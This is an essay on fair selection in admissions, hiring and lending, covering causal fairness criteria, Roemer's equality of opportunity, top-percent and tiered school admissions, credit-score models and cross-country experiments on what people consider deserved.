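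The standard requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people she might have been if her race had been different along the unfair path. Suppose one applicant has a 90 percent chance and nobody has a higher one. Her possible counterparts in the other group must then average 90 percent, so each of them must have exactly 90 percent. If those counterparts could have any test score, everyone in the other group has a 90 percent chance. The remaining members of her own group must match the average of their own counterparts, so they have a 90 percent chance too. Everyone therefore has the same chance, and with places for only half the applicants, it has to fall to 50 percent.

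The result depends on the assumption that counterparts could have any score. If race lowered every score in the disadvantaged group by exactly 10 points, each applicant would have only one counterpart, and the university could use cut-offs of 70 for one group and 60 for the other. If the groups were otherwise alike, it would admit the same top share of each, as Roemer recommends. The researchers think a uniform shift would be exceptional, because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways. Rank preservation also gives each applicant a single counterpart, so an assumption that is very hard to test can determine whether path-specific fairness leads to Roemer's rule or to a lottery.

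Measuring preparation directly, perhaps with its own exam, would also help the committee. It could then admit the best-prepared applicants, because the unfair path doesn't affect preparation. Irrelevant information can make things worse. If the committee instead learned applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could treat people of different ages differently but would still have to ignore their test scores.

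### Policies that everyone would reject

The lottery is an extreme case of a more general result. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if there is a feasible alternative that every decision maker under consideration would prefer. The decision makers in the simulation value an applicant's chance of graduating and add a bonus for belonging to the disadvantaged group, but disagree about the size of the bonus. For each causal criterion they tried, the researchers found a policy that would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class.

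These decision makers agree on how to rank applicants *within* each group. They would therefore all reject any policy that doesn't admit the highest-ranked applicants in each group down to some cut-off. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other, so a criterion that imposes several conditions on the cut-offs can be met only by coincidence.

The theorem applies to path-specific fairness and to a causal version of equalized odds. It requires decision makers to agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. It also assumes that the value they place on applicants varies continuously, so that large numbers of applicants don't tie. Under some further technical conditions, it holds for "almost every" distribution of applicants, meaning that exceptions are possible but vanishingly rare. The lottery proof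 is narrower. It doesn't cover criteria that limit an average effect, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, although the researchers expect that policies meeting those criteria are usually dominated too.

A defender of path-specific fairness could reply that the theorem assumes policies are judged only by graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks a university owes places to applicants whose schools failed them may rank applicants differently within a group, and the theorem doesn't cover such preferences. This is a fair reply to the general theorem, but it does little to justify the lottery, which gives applicants no credit for anything they have done.

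The theorem is also not an objection to Roemer's approach. Admitting the top half of each racial group requires a separate cut-off for each group. In the simulation, these cut-offs would produce the same racial mix as the lottery and more graduates.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* recommends building a preference for diversity into the university's objective instead of restricting the causal paths. The university must then choose how large a bonus to give applicants from the disadvantaged group. In the paper's simulation the bonus is 0.25, which is equivalent to a 25-percentage-point higher chance of graduating. People who disagree about which paths are fair will probably also disagree about the size of the bonus.

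### Changing someone's race

All these calculations depend on what would have happened if an applicant had been of another race or sex. Many statisticians doubt that this has a clear meaning, and their slogan is "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can change Nina's race while she stays the same person, and it isn't obvious what else would have to change with it, since her parents, her childhood and the way strangers treat her might all have been different.

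One reply is to change only what the decision maker perceives, by swapping the name on a CV or hiding an applicant's appearance. The question then has a clear meaning, but it leaves out any effect race had on Nina's education and experience before she applied. The answer therefore can't help a selector decide whether to make allowance for unequal schooling.

Another reply builds on Kusner and colleagues' view that race is shorthand for many more specific events. For example, Nina would still have been the same person if an earlier employer had hired her instead of turning her away. Researchers can study such events one at a time, but someone has to decide which to include, and the result will look a lot like Roemer's list of circumstances. Social class raises fewer difficulties of this kind, since Tom's school could have hired someone to teach advanced mathematics while he was there.

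## Admissions, hiring and lending compared

It is too late to find Tom that teacher. He is older each time he applies for a university place, a job or a loan, and each selector offers him something different. An allowance for his background that would have helped at 18 may come too late at 22, and a bank that lends to him too generously could leave him worse off than one that turns him down.

| | Admissions | Hiring | Lending |
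|---|---|---|---|
| What the selector gives | A place to study | A job, with its pay and training | Money that the borrower must pay back |
| What the label usually records | Grades or graduation | Appraisals, or how long people stay | Repayment or default |
| Circumstances the selector can usually see | School and home address | School and university | Address and income, but seldom family wealth |
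| Who pays for a mistaken acceptance | The student, and the applicant who missed the place | The employer, colleagues and customers | The lender and the borrower |
| Time left to make up for background | Several years of teaching | Some, if the job includes training | Little, unless the loan pays for education or a business |

### Ranking pupils within a school or neighbourhood

Texas has used a version of within-type rank since 1997, treating each high school as a type. Under the Texas Education Code's *Automatic Admission* section, public universities must admit recent graduates who finished in the top 10 percent of their high school class. Applicants must also have taken certain courses or reached a minimum score on the SAT or ACT entrance tests, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Texas public colleges can consider CLT in admissions, state official says* (2026).

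The University of Texas at Austin can't take everyone in the top 10 percent, so it sets a stricter cut-off. It has to fill 75 percent of its places for new Texan undergraduates by automatic admission, and it adjusts the cut-off to match. UT Austin (2025), a letter to the state's education commissioner, set it at the top 5 percent for students entering in 2027, down from the top 9 percent in 2012. In a graduating class of 400, that reduces the number of pupils guaranteed a place from 36 to 20. A pupil who comes 30th has done as well against her classmates as a pupil with the same rank in 2012, but she is no longer guaranteed a place because more Texans now finish school and apply.

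The university announces each cut-off when the pupils it applies to are starting the third of their four years at high school, with half of their grades already on record. Someone who believes in institutional desert could complain that the pupils earned those grades under a different promise.

Chicago groups pupils by neighbourhood instead. Chicago Public Schools' *GoCPS Tier Process* (2024) describes how the district scores every census tract, a small area used for counting the population, on six measures: family income, single-parent households, home language, home ownership, adults' education and test results at nearby elementary schools. The district then sorts the tracts into four tiers with roughly equal numbers of school-age children. Chicago Public Schools' *GoCPS Training on the Applications Process for SY 2026-2027* (2025) explains how selective high schools use the tiers. Half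 of an applicant's score comes from an entrance test and half from seventh-grade marks. Each school gives 30 percent of its places to the highest scorers, wherever they live, and divides the rest equally among the tiers.

A school with 400 places would thus fill 120 by score alone and give 70 to each tier. If 90 of the 120 went to pupils from the most affluent tier, that tier would get 160 places, or 40 percent, though it has only a quarter of the city's children. The scheme is a compromise between formal equality of opportunity and Roemer's version.

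Each tier gets its 70 places however many of its pupils apply. If 1,400 pupils apply in one tier and 700 in another, a pupil's chance of a place is 5 percent in the first and 10 percent in the second. Parents in the first tier might call that unfair to children who took the trouble to apply. But the applicants are about 13, too young for Roemer to hold them responsible, and he would treat a neighbourhood's habit of not applying as one more circumstance.

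A tier describes the area, so a surgeon's daughter in a poor tract competes against poor children, and a cleaner's son on an affluent street competes against rich ones. Roemer's general answer to such objections is that social scientists and policy makers want to get things approximately right, and that philosophers who produce cases of misclassification are holding them to the standard of an ideal theory. That is a good defence of the tiers as a whole, but I doubt it would satisfy the cleaner's son, because the city could have asked about his family.

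Montgomery County, in Maryland, uses a lottery to fill places in selective "magnet" programmes. Pupils enter the draw if they have good grades and score at or above the 85th percentile for their own school, as Chalkbeat reported in *What a Supreme Court case about magnet school admissions could mean* (2026), and the US Supreme Court has agreed to hear a challenge from parents. Ranking pupils within their own school compensates for differences between schools, but a pupil at the 99th percentile has no better chance in the draw than one at the 86th.

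### What happened to the students

Critics of top-percent plans worry that they admit students who can't cope. California offers a good test. From 2001 to 2011, the University of California gave a large advantage to applicants from the top 4 percent of each high school. Bleemer (2021), in *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity*, linked the records of 1.8 million applicants to their later education and earnings. He then compared applicants just above the 4 percent line with those just below it. These two groups should be almost identical in other respects, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the policy. (Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.)

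The policy led more than 10 percent of barely qualifying applicants from low-opportunity schools to enrol at a selective campus instead of a less selective public college. The 2024 version of *Top Percent Policies* reports that half of these students came from lower-income families and that their average SAT score was at the 14th percentile among their classmates. Their grades were better than those scores would suggest, and attending a more selective campus led them to graduate earlier. In their late twenties, they earned over $1,000 more for each percentage point by which their campus's graduation rate exceeded that of the college they would otherwise have attended. For a student who attended a campus with a 75 percent graduation rate instead of a college with a 60 percent rate, that is more than $15,000.

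The gain also appears larger than the average gain that students with higher test scores get from attending a more selective university. This is strong evidence that a high rank at a poor school reflects something the SAT doesn't measure. But the evidence applies to students near the 4 percent line, and a university that extended the guarantee to the top 20 percent couldn't count on the same result.

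Selective universities have limited places, so admitting some students displaces others. Black, Denning and Rothstein (2023), in *Winners and Losers?*, studied how the introduction of Texas's admissions rule affected both groups. Highly ranked students at disadvantaged schools gained access to selective universities, and their college enrolment and graduation rose. Lower-ranked students at advantaged schools tended to lose access and moved towards less selective colleges, but their overall enrolment, graduation and earnings did not fall.

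A study can miss a small harm, so this doesn't prove that nobody was harmed. But if the places were worth more to the students who gained them than to those who lost them, people can support the Texas rule without taking a view on who deserved a place.

The economist Mountjoy found that low-income students gain less in earnings from university admission than other students do. They spend more time enrolled but complete fewer degrees and choose less lucrative subjects. He also found that attending any university makes more difference than attending a more selective one. These findings are hard to reconcile with Bleemer's results, unless pupils near the top of their class are unusual among low-income students. If Mountjoy is right about most low-income students, a state with limited money would do better to get more pupils into some university than to change who attends the most selective ones.

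Chicago's tiers have had disappointing academic results. Barrow, Sartain and de la Torre (2020), in *Increasing Access to Selective High Schools through Place-Based Affirmative Action*, also compared applicants on either side of the admission line and found that the selective schools did not raise test scores overall. Pupils from poorer neighbourhoods got lower grades there and became less likely to attend a selective college, possibly because they now ranked lower among their classmates. But they felt safer and had better relationships with teachers and other pupils, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

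This result suggests that the two kinds of scheme can conflict. A girl who would have come third out of 200 at her neighbourhood school might come 60th out of 200 at a selective one. If her state also had a top-percent law, she would lose her guaranteed university place by going to the selective school.

### Reading a CV in context

Some employers, including British law firms, now do something similar with job applications. In *contextual recruitment*, the employer compares an applicant's exam grades with the usual results at their school. Suppose a firm normally interviews people with at least 130 exam points. One applicant has 120 points from a school where the average is 85, and another has 135 from a school where the average is 130. Under the usual rule, the firm interviews only the second applicant. A contextual recruiter sees that the first is 35 points above her school's average and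 the second is 5 above his, and interviews both.

Tom would benefit from this. He and Ruth have the same degree, but his school results would look better when compared with his classmates' results. His night shifts would still not count, because he left them off his CV.

A firm might recruit this way because it thinks grades from weak schools understate what people can do. If so, it is only trying to predict job performance more accurately, and it should expect better staff. Or it might think that Tom deserves credit for getting as far as he did, even if he turns out to be no better at the job than his grades suggest. Both reasons support interviewing the same people, but only the second supports continuing if contextual recruits do worse than other staff.

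There is little direct evidence on how contextual recruits perform at work. The California study comes closest because it follows people into employment, but a wage partly reflects the name of the university on a CV. A firm could compare its own recruits' appraisals, but if interviewers are harder on applicants with low grades, those who pass will be unusually impressive, and their good appraisals won't show that the firm was right about the grades. The firm would learn more by choosing at random which applicants near the cut-off to interview, hiring as usual after that, and comparing how the two groups fare.

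A mistaken allowance also does much less harm at this stage than later. Interviewing the wrong person wastes about an hour, and the firm can check her ability before it offers her a job. If the firm adds the same allowance to the final score, a mistake means paying a salary to the wrong person.

### Loans that borrowers can't repay

A student who fails a course has wasted some time and money, but a borrower who defaults also owes a debt and will find it harder to borrow again. Lydia Liu and co-authors built this into a 2018 model of lending, which Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) call foundational in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*. In the model, a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. A bank that lends to more members of a disadvantaged group to satisfy a fairness metric can therefore lower that group's average score.

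The arithmetic is simple. Suppose repayment raises a score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. For someone whose chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change is

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. Suppose also that the bank makes £1 on each loan that is repaid and loses £4 on each default. Its expected profit is 5*p* − 4, so it wants borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent.

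When borrowers have a 67 to 80 percent chance of repaying, they gain on average and the bank loses, so the two sides' interests conflict and there is a case for asking the bank to be more generous. Below 67 percent, both sides lose on average. If demographic parity required the bank to lend to people with a 50 percent chance of repaying, their credit scores would fall by an average of 37.5 points.

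Borrowers care about more than their credit scores. Someone may need the money so badly that she would sensibly accept a 50% risk of default. Her chance of repaying also varies with the interest rate and the size of the instalments. Several derivations of fairness metrics treat approval as a benefit in itself, and the model is still a useful warning against doing so.

Lowering the threshold is only one way to help. Because it knows little about them, the bank might give each of 100 applicants from poorer homes a 70 percent chance of repaying, even though 60 of them have a 90 percent chance and the other 40 have a 40 percent chance. At its usual threshold, the bank would reject them all.

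| Policy | Loans | Total change in credit scores | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Threshold lowered to 70 percent | 100 | +750 | −£50 |
| Usual threshold, with better data | 60 | +3,150 | +£30 |

Better data, such as a record of rent payments, would let the bank find the 60 good borrowers and make money on them. It would not lend to the other 40, whose scores would have fallen by an average of 60 points if they had received loans. Where a bank is rejecting people because it can't tell them apart, using such data seems clearly better than lowering the threshold, provided applicants don't mind handing over the records.

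But it doesn't help the other 40. Some of them may be like the borrower who misses an instalment when he is ill because his parents can't pay it for him. More data would only make the bank surer that he is a bad risk. He will have the same opportunity as a borrower with richer parents only if someone else provides the support those parents give, for instance by insuring him against missed instalments or paying part of his interest.

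If a government repays the bank after a default, the bank will be more willing to lend, but the borrower may be left with a ruined credit record. If the government instead pays the instalments while the borrower is ill, he keeps his record and the bank gets its money. A lender concerned with equal opportunity should look for better data first, and a government should subsidise the people whom better data can't help. Lowering the threshold makes most sense for borrowers in the middle range, who would gain from a loan that the bank would rather not make.

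### The surgeon's patients

Equality of opportunity concerns fairness among people who want the same position. It leaves out those who depend on whoever gets it, a limit Roemer insists on in his own theory. He says people laugh at the idea of giving short players an equal chance in professional basketball because there are only a handful of players and millions of fans. He would still give short pupils an equal chance to join a high school team, since some of them might become coaches.

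He argues that merit should count for more the closer a selection decision is to the people who will use the work. Spending on early education should aim only to equalise children's achievements. High school admissions should mostly have the same aim, with some concern for producing skilled adults. Medical schools should consider both merit and opportunity. The exams that qualify surgeons should depend on merit alone, because those who pass will start operating on people straight away.

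Roemer imagines a "militant meritocrat" who replies that the steps are connected. If selective high schools admit more disadvantaged pupils, medical schools will have weaker applicants, and the examiners will eventually have to lower the standard to get enough surgeons. Roemer regards this as an empirical question. If it were true, he would conclude that the disadvantage has to be corrected before medical school.

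The California results are some evidence against the meritocrat, since students with low test scores did well once admitted, but they don't show what would happen in an operating theatre. New York illustrates how much may be left to correct by the time pupils reach high school. Stuyvesant is the most competitive of eight public high schools there that select by a single test. In 2026, three of its nearly 800 offers went to black pupils, who make up more than 19 percent of pupils in the city, according to Chalkbeat's *New year, same SHSAT story*. Roemer, writing about a year in which ten black pupils got in, doubted that a lower pass mark or crash courses for the test were good policies. He thought improving the elementary schools would be much better, and that ending homelessness and family poverty might also be necessary.

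Distance from the customer is only a rough guide. A supermarket cashier serves the public directly, but a slightly slower cashier does little harm. An engineer who inspects aircraft parts may never meet a passenger, but her mistakes could kill hundreds. It seems better to ask how much worse the work would be and how badly that would hurt somebody. By that test, the accounting firm has more freedom in choosing a trainee, whose work a senior colleague will check, than in choosing a partner. A bank should also consider its other customers, who may pay higher interest if it makes many bad loans.

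### Should private firms pay?

Many people accept that Tom has a claim to some help but deny that the accounting firm should provide it. The firm didn't choose his school. If it hires less qualified people out of fairness, the cost falls on its owners, staff and clients, none of whom are especially to blame, and a rival that doesn't do the same can undercut it. Help funded by taxes would spread the cost over everybody.

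This is a reasonable argument about real differences in skill, but it doesn't apply when the firm has misread an applicant's grades, because correcting that mistake should make the firm money. It also doesn't help a firm that has contributed to the disadvantage, for example by offering work experience only to clients' children.

Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *RAWLSNET*, would move the correction to an earlier stage. They want employers to go on hiring the best qualified people, since nobody wants a bridge designed by someone who never studied engineering. Their software takes a diagram that links talent, family status, test results, college and jobs. It then looks for college admission rates that would make

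*Q* ⊥ *S* | *J*

where *Q* is getting a good job, *S* is family status and *J* is talent and ambition. This is Rawls's fair equality of opportunity in symbols.

An example shows how much this can demand of a college. Suppose that, among equally talented and ambitious people, those from richer homes have an 80 percent chance of a good job if they attend a prestigious college and a 40 percent chance if they don't. For those from poorer homes, the figures are 60 and 20 percent. If the college admits half of the richer group, that group's overall chance is 60 percent, and the poorer group can match it only if the college admits every one of them. If the college admits three quarters of the richer group, their chance rises to 70 percent, which no admission rate can give the poorer group. The software then settles for the nearest it can get. (It also needs to know how talent is distributed, which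 a real college could only estimate.)

The college has to do so much because richer people do better in the job market than others with the same talent and education. Some of that gap may come from things employers can't control, such as whether a graduate can afford to move to London. But if employers simply prefer a certain accent, the college is giving up places to make up for a preference they could drop without losing anything. A firm that adds to the disadvantage can't fairly say that dealing with it is someone else's responsibility.

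Where the gap in skill is real, the government can pay for training and leave the hiring to the firm. If Tom needed £2,000 of extra training to reach Ruth's standard, a grant of £2,000 would remove the firm's reason to prefer her. This answers the complaint about cost better than a bonus on his score would, because the clients get a competent accountant and the firm isn't put at a disadvantage to its rivals. It wouldn't work for every post, since some skills take longer to acquire than any employer can wait.

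If no such grant exists, leaving compensation to taxpayers means that Tom bears the whole burden himself. He is no more to blame for his school than the firm is, and he has less money. I think that justifies asking a large firm to make modest allowances, such as extra interviews and some training, but not asking it to hire people who can't do the work.

Spending money once to close a gap between groups may not keep it closed. Pokharel and colleagues modelled two groups that start out identical and compete for college places over many generations. The college always takes qualified applicants first and gives those in each group the same chance. If 40 people in one group and 20 in the other are qualified, and there are 30 places, it admits 20 from the first and 10 from the second. When the groups also get the same treatment outside college, gaps between them fade on average but keep reopening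 by chance, and they last longer when a place is worth more. If people in the leading group who miss out on college get even slightly more help than their counterparts in the other group, perhaps through better-connected friends, the gap can become permanent. The model is deliberately simple and can't replace evidence about real families, but it gives governments a reason to keep checking for gaps after closing them.

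## What people in different countries regard as deserved

Any allowance Tom gets leaves somebody else worse off, and people will accept that more willingly if they think his background has kept him from something he deserves. Economists have studied what people think others deserve by asking them to divide real money between strangers. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, September 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, which had more than 65,000 participants in 60 countries.

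### Two workers and six dollars

The polling company Gallup ran the experiment in 2018 with at least 1,000 people in each country. Each participant, or "spectator", heard about two real workers from an online job site who had done the same task. One was due to receive $6 (adjusted for local prices) and the other nothing. The spectator could leave the payments unchanged, move $1.50 to the worker who was due nothing, or give each worker $3.

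The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three versions. In the first, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the second, the money had gone to the more productive worker. The third also used a lottery, but half of any money the spectator moved disappeared, so an equal split left each worker with $2.

The researchers measured inequality as the gap between the two payments divided by their total, which is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split. In an early presentation of *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) reported that spectators left inequality 0.259 higher when productivity had decided the payments than when a lottery had. Making redistribution cost half the money moved raised inequality by only 0.050, about a fifth as much.

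### How the researchers count fairness views

The researchers distinguish three views. *Egalitarians* think inequality is unfair whether it comes from performance or luck. *Meritocrats* accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. *Libertarians* accept both.

Because each spectator made only one decision, nobody can tell which view a particular person holds. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Attitudes to inequality* how to estimate each view's share of the population instead. Suppose 30 percent of spectators in the productivity version split the money equally (the egalitarians), and 35 percent in the lottery version leave the payments unequal (the libertarians). The remaining 35 percent of the population must be meritocrats, who would accept inequality in the productivity version but not in the lottery version. The calculation depends on random assignment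 making the groups alike, and on the assumption that nobody would accept a lottery's result but object to rewarding productivity.

The labels are imprecise. Productivity at a small online task depends on talent and practice as well as effort. A luck egalitarian might split the money equally because she thinks the faster worker was born faster. The researchers would classify her as an egalitarian, even though she would pay more to someone who had tried harder. A follower of Roemer would want to know the workers' backgrounds before deciding, but the spectators did not have that information.

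### Norway, the United States and China

*Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, reports an earlier experiment that used the same three versions with 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Americans left average inequality of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24, a gap close to the real difference in income inequality between the two countries. Meritocrats were about equally common, at 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians. The countries differed mainly because the United States had more libertarians and Norway more egalitarians. Conservatives accepted more inequality than others in both countries, but this gap was smaller than the one between the countries.

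The 60-country experiment shows a wider range. The table gives some countries' ranks in the 2020 results, from 1 (the least inequality, or the smallest difference between the two versions) to 60 (the most inequality, or the largest difference).

| Country | Inequality after a lottery | Inequality after a productivity contest | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
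| Canada | 2 | 42 | 60 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 54 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

Canadians and Norwegians both objected strongly to inequality from a lottery, but Canadians were much readier to let the more productive worker keep the money. In Bangladesh and China it made little difference how the inequality had come about, though for different reasons. Bangladeshis left less inequality than anyone else when productivity had decided the payments, while Chinese spectators tended to leave the payments alone in both versions. (Countries a few places apart may differ only by chance.)

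The researchers describe meritocracy as mainly a Western view, and there is good evidence for this as a tendency. Across the 60 countries, the share of meritocrats correlates with average income (on a logarithmic scale) at 0.62. But the source of the inequality mattered more to Egyptians, Jordanians and Turks than to Americans, and less to Germans and Spaniards than to people in most other countries. The correlation also doesn't show whether meritocratic values help countries grow rich or whether people come to approve of the institutions they already live under.

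Exact shares for most countries are harder to establish. *A global geography of justice*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, puts meritocrats at about 50 percent of participants worldwide, egalitarians at about 30 percent and libertarians at just under 20 percent. These shares don't fit the article's own figure of 0.366 for average inequality in the lottery version. No spectator can leave inequality above 1, so at least 36.6 percent must have left the payments unequal, and the method in *Attitudes to inequality* would count all of them as libertarians. If 30 percent are egalitarians, at most about a third can be meritocrats.

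The same article reports that 35 to 40 percent of people in China and parts of East Asia accept inequality from luck. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, instead reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. The release is more consistent with the 2020 rankings, in which China and India were among the three countries where people left the most inequality in place after a lottery.

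### What a spectator's choice can hide

A spectator who leaves a lottery winner with all the money doesn't necessarily think the winner deserves it. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, said in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in different cultures may understand "luck" differently, and that in some cultures there is no such thing because everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who believes this would not see the lottery version as a case of luck.

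*Fair or Unfair?*, an article from the Norwegian School of Economics, describes a study in which adults in Shanghai and Norway divided rewards between children. Adults in both places accepted more inequality when it came from merit, but merit made a bigger difference in Norway. Adults in both places also broadly agreed that children should learn that life is not always fair, and those in Shanghai agreed more strongly. The people who held this belief most firmly were also more willing to leave the rewards unequal. Some of them may have thought the inequality was undeserved but good for the children, so an employer who treated their choices as judgments about what the children deserved could misunderstand them.

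People may also disagree about what a meritocrat should want to equalise. IPSP's policy brief *Value in equality* (2025) reports that 38.7 percent of respondents wanted to redistribute initial opportunities, 25.6 percent wanted to redistribute final outcomes and 35.2 percent wanted no redistribution. The brief calls the first group "Opportunity Meritocrats". Spectators who could only move money after the work was done could not express a preference for redistributing opportunities. Someone who wants better schools for children like Tom, and open competition after that, might leave the more productive worker with all $6.

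### When circumstances discourage effort

Unlike a lottery that decides payments after the work is finished, family background can affect how hard people work, because they may try less hard when they expect to gain less by it. The economist Peter Andre tested this situation in *Shallow Meritocracy* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025).

Andre asked participants in the United States how much money pairs of workers deserved. One worker in each pair was randomly given a higher rate of pay per piece of work. In some cases the workers knew their rates before they decided how much to do, so a low rate could discourage the worker who had it. In others they did not know. Participants made no allowance for this discouragement. They were no more generous to the low-paid worker when she knew her rate, and they rewarded the same observed effort equally whether the worker had the high rate or the low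 one.

Suppose a worker on the high rate completes 20 pieces, a worker on the low rate completes 10, and each amount is the median for that worker's group. Roemer would say they tried equally hard. Someone who judges by observed effort would give the first worker two thirds of the money. Andre's participants tended to judge by observed effort, so they would probably not accept within-type rank as a measure of what Ruth and Tom deserve.

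Andre gives two explanations. Some participants believed on principle that people should answer for what they actually do, whatever influenced them. Others accepted that the low rate had affected the worker's choice, but did not correct for it because nobody knew how much she would have done at the higher rate.

These explanations have different consequences for a selector. Participants of the second kind lacked a counterfactual, such as what Nina's experience would have been outside her group, which the causal methods are meant to estimate. A credible estimate might persuade them to make an allowance, but it would not persuade participants of the first kind, who don't think the counterfactual matters.

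Andre's result also does not necessarily extend to every disadvantage. A worker on a low rate can still do the task but has less reason to. Tom's school taught no advanced mathematics, so he could not have learned it there however keen he was. People may be more willing to make allowance for missing teaching than for weak incentives, since the gap was clearly not his choice. Or they may be less willing, if they see only a lower mark and take it for lower ability. An experiment that varied only teaching or access to work could get a different result from Andre's without either being wrong.

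### Talent as luck that people may keep

Under the control test, inherited ability counts as a circumstance, but most Americans don't seem to see it that way. Björn Bartling and four colleagues found in a large survey, summarised in NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026), that Americans accept inequality caused by talent more readily than inequality caused by luck. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how far people thought each was within a person's control.

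The researchers then ran an experiment to find out why. The results suggested that people think individuals own what their talent produces, provided they have acted on it, even though the talent is outside their control. It made no difference whether the talent was linked to a personal or an impersonal characteristic.

A luck egalitarian will call this inconsistent, because a gift for numbers and a winning lottery ticket are equally unearned. A defender of the public's view can answer that a gifted accountant still has to do the accounts, whereas a lottery winner only has to collect the money. That is a reason to pay the accountant for her work, but a weaker reason to pay her twice as much as someone who works just as hard and gets half as much done.

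If the public in an accounting firm's country shares these Americans' view, the firm's task is easier, whether or not the view is right. Rewarding ability will offend few people's sense of fairness, while trying to remove the effects of ability from the firm's scores would offend more.

### Values and beliefs about causes

Two people with the same values can still disagree about Tom. A meritocrat who thinks exam results mostly reflect hard work may oppose any allowance for his school, while one who thinks they mostly reflect teaching may support it. Unlike people in real life, spectators in the experiments are told exactly what caused the inequality, so differences between their choices should reveal their values.

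The researchers therefore also asked participants why the rich in their own country are richer than the poor. Participants rated possible reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and elsewhere, they rated opportunities provided by parents or other relatives highest, and hard work and inborn ability lowest. For each of the two lowest-rated reasons, the most common answer worldwide was "strongly disagree".

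People in many countries accept unequal pay for unequal performance but doubt that performance explains the inequality around them. Participants gave an average answer of 4.19 out of 5 when asked whether their government should try to reduce economic differences between rich and poor. Someone with these beliefs can support a good deal of redistribution and still think people should keep what they earn.

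The 2020 presentation reported that participants' values and their beliefs about the causes of inequality were uncorrelated, but that each was associated with their political attitudes. People who left less inequality in the experiment wanted more redistribution, as did people who attributed inequality to luck or family background. Those who attributed it to hard work wanted less. A firm that surveyed the public about its selection policy would therefore need to ask about both values and beliefs. Otherwise, if most people opposed an allowance for applicants from weak schools, the firm would not know whether they thought bad teaching didn't justify one or thought the teaching was fine. Evidence about schools might change the second opinion but not the first.

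Even researchers find inborn ability hard to classify. In 2020, Almås and colleagues listed it with luck and family opportunities as a matter of background. Two years later, in *Attitudes to inequality*, the same four economists grouped it with hard work as a source "related to merit". Both classifications are reasonable, since people don't choose their ability but it helps them perform. Anyone who reports how far the public attributes success to merit therefore has to decide whether to count ability as merit.

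### Who believes what

Success may also shape people's beliefs about what causes it. *Attitudes to inequality* reports that people with higher incomes and more education are less likely to think that the rich got ahead by being selfish, though this could reflect a real difference in experience. *Misperceiving economic success* (2025) offers better evidence of cause and effect. In a large experiment in the United States, economic rewards changed people's beliefs about whether success depends on effort or luck, and those beliefs then changed how much inequality they accepted. Successful participants also preferred not to learn the true reasons for their success.

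This should concern a firm that asks its own partners which traits reflect effort, because they have all done well under the existing rules and may sincerely believe that those rules reward hard work.

Views of what is fair also vary with family background. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues asked a representative sample of Norwegian 15-year-olds whether to equalise the pay of two workers, one of whom had earned three times as much as the other by being more productive. More than 50 percent of those from low-status families chose equality, compared with about 20 percent of the rest. The choice could not separate meritocrats from libertarians. The two groups were equally selfish when dividing money between themselves and somebody else, which suggests that they disagreed about what was fair rather than how much fairness mattered.

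*Value in equality* is a little at odds with this, since its rich and poor respondents had surprisingly similar demands for redistribution. Both groups gave most weight to how much effort the poor made. Status may therefore affect some judgments more than others, and including poorer people on a panel won't necessarily change its answer.

### When nobody knows the cause

A selector seldom knows how much of an applicant's record comes from performance, and uncertainty can make people with the same values act differently. In *A meritocratic origin of egalitarian behavior*, Cappelen, Möllerström and colleagues (2022) told spectators only the probability that performance rather than a coin flip had decided which of two workers got the higher payment. This uncertainty led meritocrats to choose more equal payments.

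Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that performance determines which worker gets the higher payment, and a 50 percent chance that a coin flip does. The coin flip also favors the better performer half the time, so the higher-paid worker is the better performer in 75 percent of cases. A cautious meritocrat might split the money equally to avoid giving everything to the wrong person, and would then look like an egalitarian.

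Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that mistakes in reasoning can also make meritocrats act as if they held a different view of fairness. In many situations with limited information, meritocrats who neglect the signal in front of them act like egalitarians, while those who neglect the *base rate*, meaning how common something is in general, act like libertarians. An admissions officer who ignores a good exam mark because luck might explain it is neglecting the signal. One who takes the mark at face value, although she knows that most applicants with such marks had private tutors, is neglecting the base rate. A university that saw these two officers disagree might think they had different views of what applicants deserve, when both are meritocrats who need training in statistics.

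### From dividing money to allocating jobs and loans

Someone who thinks two workers should get $3 each can divide the money that way, but a firm can't split a trainee post between two applicants without changing the job. The closest equivalent to an equal split is probably a coin toss. People who divide money equally may not want to choose employees that way, particularly if one candidate is better and customers depend on the work. Equal treatment is even harder to apply to lending, because a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it.

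The finding that cost matters little doesn't show that patients would accept a less skilled surgeon so that medical students could have equal opportunities. In the costly version, only a few dollars were lost when spectators moved money, and none of it was their own. An experimental lottery also isn't much like family background. It happens once and doesn't change the workers, whereas a childhood affects what people know, what they want and how they behave at an interview.

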